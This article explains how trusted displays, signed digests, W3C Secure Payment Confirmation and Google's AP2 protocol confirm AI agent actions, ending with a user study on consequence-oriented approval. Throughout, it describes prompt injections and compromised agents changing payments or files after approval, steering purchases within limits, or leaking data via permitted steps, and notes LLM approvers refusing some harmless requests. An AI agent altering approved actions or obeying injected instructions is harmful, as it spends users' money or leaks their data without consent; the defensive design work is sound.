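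Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, including those to payees on a trusted list the customer has created and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. They may also skip it for remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the total or number of these payments since the last strong authentication stays within a limit. The customer has to authenticate strongly to create or change the trusted list, or to start a series of repeated payments.

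These exemptions resemble the "always" permissions in coding agents, but most are narrower. An exemption for repeated payments covers one amount and one payee, whereas a rule that allows every "python" command lets an agent do almost anything. The trusted list is the broadest of these exemptions because it doesn't limit the amount.

### How software fixes an action

The same idea can apply to any action whose details a program can list. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway for this, which runs on a different machine from the agent. It works in five steps:

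1. **List the fields.** Trusted code takes the action the agent has requested and lists the details that determine its effect, such as the amount and the payee. It writes them in a standard order and format, because the same payment could otherwise appear in several forms. It also adds a one-time number and an expiry time.
2. **Display them.** The code shows the user this list and keeps any explanation from the agent separate.
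3. **Compute a digest.** A digest is a short string calculated from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a different digest, and there is no known practical way to find two sets of data with the same one.
4. **Sign the digest.** The user's device signs it with a private key, usually after checking a fingerprint or PIN. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.
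5. **Execute the action once.** The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and the one-time number. It then runs the action it listed and refuses to use the same approval again.

The list shown in the second step is the trusted display. "What you see is what you sign" holds here because the display and the digest come from the same list.

An ordinary passkey provides only the fourth step. A passkey is a pair of keys that a device uses to prove who its owner is, usually to sign in to a website. The site sends a challenge, normally a random number, which the device signs without displaying. A developer can put the digest into the challenge, as Kodathala and colleagues do, but the user still sees only what the page shows. If the agent controls that page, the user may validly sign an action they never saw.

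Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as approvers. The models caught far more mismatches when they read a trusted display than when they read the agent's own description, but they also refused some harmless requests.

In these experiments, confirming on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine. A phone should still help if an attacker takes over that machine, but many assistants could probably spare users the second device.

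In many agent frameworks, the action that runs can still differ from the one the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and found this problem in four of the eight they could assess for it.

### When 40 euros become 400

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice for 40 euros. Trusted code lists the amount, the plumber's name and account number, the user's own account, a one-time number and an expiry time five minutes away. The user reads the list on a phone and approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone signs a digest of the list.

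The assistant then sends the payment and the signed approval to the bank. The bank computes a new digest from the payment it received and compares it with the signed one.

| Payment the bank receives | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 euros to the plumber | Matches | The bank pays |
| 400 euros to the plumber | Doesn't match | The bank refuses |
| 40 euros to another account | Doesn't match | The bank refuses |
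| The first payment again | Matches, but the one-time number is used up | The bank refuses |
| 400 euros, after the phone displayed 400 | Matches | The bank pays |

If the amount changes from 40 to 400 after the user approves a payment, the bank refuses it without needing to know whether a prompt injection or a misplaced decimal point caused the change. If the new amount is correct, the user has to approve it.

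In the last row, the amount was already wrong when the phone displayed it. The digest does not help because it matches the wrong payment. Only the user can catch the error, by noticing that the display shows 400 but the invoice is for 40. The digest therefore protects against changes made after approval, and the trusted display gives the user a chance to notice earlier ones.

### Secure Payment Confirmation in the browser

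*Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is a draft standard from W3C, the web's main standards body, for payments in online shops. It has the browser draw the confirmation. The shop's page starts the process, but neither the page nor a malicious script running in it can bypass the browser's display.

The shop gets a random challenge from the customer's bank, along with identifiers for the customer's passkeys. It passes these to the browser with the details of the payment. The browser shows the details and asks the customer to agree. The customer can decline or choose another way to authenticate. If they agree, the device verifies the customer and signs.

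The signature covers the total and its currency, the payee's name or web address, and the description of the card or other payment method. It also covers the bank's challenge and the address of the site that made the request. The shop forwards the signed data to the bank, which has to compare each item with what it expected.

This comparison is essential because the shop supplies the details that the browser displays. In W3C's example, a shop tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but has the browser show $1. The signed data contains the $1, so the bank can see the mismatch and refuse the payment. In most online payments today, the bank has to trust that the shop showed the right amount.

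Banks could use ordinary passkeys and put the payment details in the challenge, but W3C lists several problems with this. The challenge is meant to stop someone reusing an old signature, each bank would probably invent its own format, and no standard requires the browser to display the challenge's contents. Regulators may want evidence that the customer saw the details as well as signed them.

The browser's display can include a picture of the card. If the picture comes from a server, the signature covers only the picture's address, and the server could later return a different picture. W3C points out that a bank gets better evidence when the request contains the picture itself.

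The signed fields don't include the goods or the delivery address, so if an agent orders the wrong shoes from the right shop at the expected price, the confirmation will look correct. The standard also doesn't cover purchases made while the customer is away, because the customer has to be there to approve each one.

Secure Payment Confirmation has moved slowly towards becoming a finished standard. W3C (2023) announced in June 2023 that it had become a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage in W3C's process, and the July 2026 version is still a draft at that stage. W3C requires two independent implementations before the specification can advance. Shops must use another method for customers whose browsers don't support it.

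### Google's protocol for purchases by agents

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases that an agent makes on a user's behalf. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is continuing the work. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 therefore assigns the confirmation to a component called the Trusted Surface, which must run on deterministic code and leave no processing to a language model. It can be in the same app as the agent if the two are kept separate. This is convenient for users, but they have to trust the app's developer to keep them separate.

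When the user is present, the shop prepares a signed checkout that lists the goods and prices. The agent uses it to draw up two documents, which AP2 calls mandates. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase of those goods, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The Trusted Surface shows both to the user, who approves them, usually with a fingerprint or similar check. The Trusted Surface then signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.

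The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the payment method and a digest of the shop's checkout. The digest links the payment to one order. The company that provides the payment details can check the payment without seeing what the user bought, while the shop checks that the approved checkout is the one it created. If the agent replaces the shoes with a different pair at the same price, the checkout's digest changes and no longer matches the approval, whereas Secure Payment Confirmation wouldn't detect the replacement.

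AP2 allows either the Trusted Surface to sign with a key that belongs to the user, or the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key. In the second case, shops have to trust the company's assurance that the user agreed. This is easier for users, who don't have to set up a key, but it provides weaker evidence if a user later disputes a purchase.

Even a signature with the user's own key doesn't prove what the user saw. Kodathala and colleagues point out that it proves which data the device signed, but that the user saw the same data only if the display code showed it accurately. AP2's documentation is less careful and says that the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw if there is a dispute.

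### What happens when the user is away

Some purchases only make sense if the agent can act alone. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives as examples buying shoes when their price drops below $100 and buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The user can't approve the exact purchase in advance because nobody knows the final price or when the purchase will happen.

The user instead signs a set of limits, which AP2 calls an open mandate. The limits can specify the acceptable goods and shops, a range for the amount, a total budget for repeated purchases, and the dates on which the agent may pay. The mandate also includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.

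In AP2's sample, a user authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. When the agent finds the shoes for $199, it signs the exact purchase with its own key and presents it with the user's signed limits. The shop checks that the user authorised those goods, and the payment companies check the amount and the payee. If the shop can't tell whether an order meets the conditions, it can require the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

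Code outside the agent enforces the limits, so a prompt injection can't raise a $200 limit to $2,000. It can still influence what the agent chooses within the limits. If the user allows any running shoes under $200 from any of ten shops, an injection may lead the agent to pick a poor pair at $199. Narrower limits reduce this risk but make it more likely that the agent finds nothing to buy.

AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting further open mandates until it learns that the previous attempt failed. This rule is meant to prevent duplicate purchases, but it is weak protection if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent itself has to follow it. A budget is stronger because the companies that check each payment keep the running total.

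A confirmation can go wrong even when all the signatures are valid. AP2's documentation defines the limits of an amount range in cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The example for a budget also seems to use dollars. If the Trusted Surface reads a number as dollars and the payment company reads it as cents, the digest will still match for both. The display and the check therefore need to interpret each field with the same code, or at least pass the same tests.

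A limit such as "up to $200" doesn't meet the dynamic linking requirement by itself, because the European rule ties the code to a specific amount. A European bank might have to use an exemption or ask the user again once the agent knows the price.

### Email and file changes are harder to list

A short list describes a payment well because the bank does little more than move the stated amount to the stated account. For other actions, a short list may leave out what matters most to the user.

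| Action | Details that trusted code can list | What the user may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, payee, account, date | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| Email | All recipients, the text, a digest of each attachment | Where an attachment's contents came from |
| Deleting a file | The file's name, location and size | What else depends on the file |
| Running a script | The command and a digest of the script | What the script will do |

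Trusted code can protect an email from changes as firmly as it can a payment. Once the user has approved a digest that covers the recipients, the text and the attachments, the agent can't add a recipient or replace a file. Getting the user to check all of this is harder, because few people will read a 40-page attachment before sending it. If the display shows only the recipients and the subject, the user approves a lot of text they haven't seen.

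File changes vary more than payments. For an edit to a document, the application can show the old and new text side by side. A script may change hundreds of files, and its effects may depend on what it finds when it runs. The digest limits the user's approval to this script, but a user who can't read code won't know what the script does. In that case, it is better to show the user the resulting changes before they become final, as YoloFS does.

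Some actions also look harmless unless the user knows what came before. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, but the file contains every line of the invoices. A list of the action's fields wouldn't reveal the problem.

### A study of consequence-oriented approval

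Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose showing the consequence of an action together with the history that explains it. Their interface quotes the user's original instruction and lists the exact action awaiting approval. Above the buttons, one sentence states the combined effect, for example that the auditor would receive an attachment that comes from raw invoice rows. The interface doesn't label this effect a violation, so the user has to compare it with the instruction. The user can also open the recorded events that support the sentence.

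Trusted code creates the record by logging the agent's tool calls, never by relying on the agent's account. When the agent creates a file, the code lists every source the agent used for it. This can overstate the connection, since the agent may have read a source without copying anything from it. A genuine summary also comes from the raw rows, so the record has to show what the agent did with them.

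In a user study, the researchers compared this interface with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each interface. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
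|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

About three quarters of the improvement between the first and last rows came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising that information is less certain. After adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the consequence view than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, so there may be no benefit or even a small disadvantage.

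The consequence view seemed to save time compared with the log. People also answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly with it, though that difference was uncertain too. The two interfaces did equally badly when a violation depended on several earlier steps, with seven harmful approvals out of 30 for each. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The study has other limitations. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and didn't register it in advance. Half the requests volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Real users see far fewer harmful requests, so approval fatigue would probably make them less careful.

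Refusals of harmless requests would also matter more in daily use. If one request in 100 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, users shown the consequence view would have about a three-in-four chance of stopping the harmful request, but would refuse about 14 harmless ones. Users shown the short description would refuse about eight harmless requests, but would have less than an even chance of stopping the harmful one.

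Hossain and colleagues separately tested whether their software could find violations without human help. It detected 107 of 120, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. When the software blocked both the violations it found and the cases it couldn't judge, successful harmful runs fell from 52 to six out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to seven with another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

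Both agents used small models, and the software had a complete record of their actions. When the software had only part of that record, detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%, and the agents completed only about 77% of their harmless tasks. An assistant that works with many outside services may often have an incomplete record, since those services may not report everything they do.

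The consequence sentence also creates a risk, because users may believe it when it is wrong. The researchers recommend linking each claim to its evidence and stating clearly when evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people notice an incorrect sentence.

### A truthful display can still lead to a harmful approval

A trusted display shows the user what an action is, but not whether it is a good idea. If someone forges an invoice for 400 euros, the display will correctly show 400 euros and the name on the invoice, and the user will approve the payment because they believe they owe the money. The signature then makes the approval harder to dispute, since it proves that the user's device authorised this exact payment.

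In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people using the consequence view still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, even though the screen showed the facts. Some may have misunderstood the facts, and others may not have read them closely.

The European Commission also requires banks to monitor transactions for fraud, taking into account the amount, known fraud methods and signs of malware, so a bank can question a payment even when the customer has properly approved it. A developer could protect an agent's users in a similar way by limiting how much the agent can spend in a day or delaying its first payment to a new payee. Users would sometimes have to wait to pay a legitimate bill.
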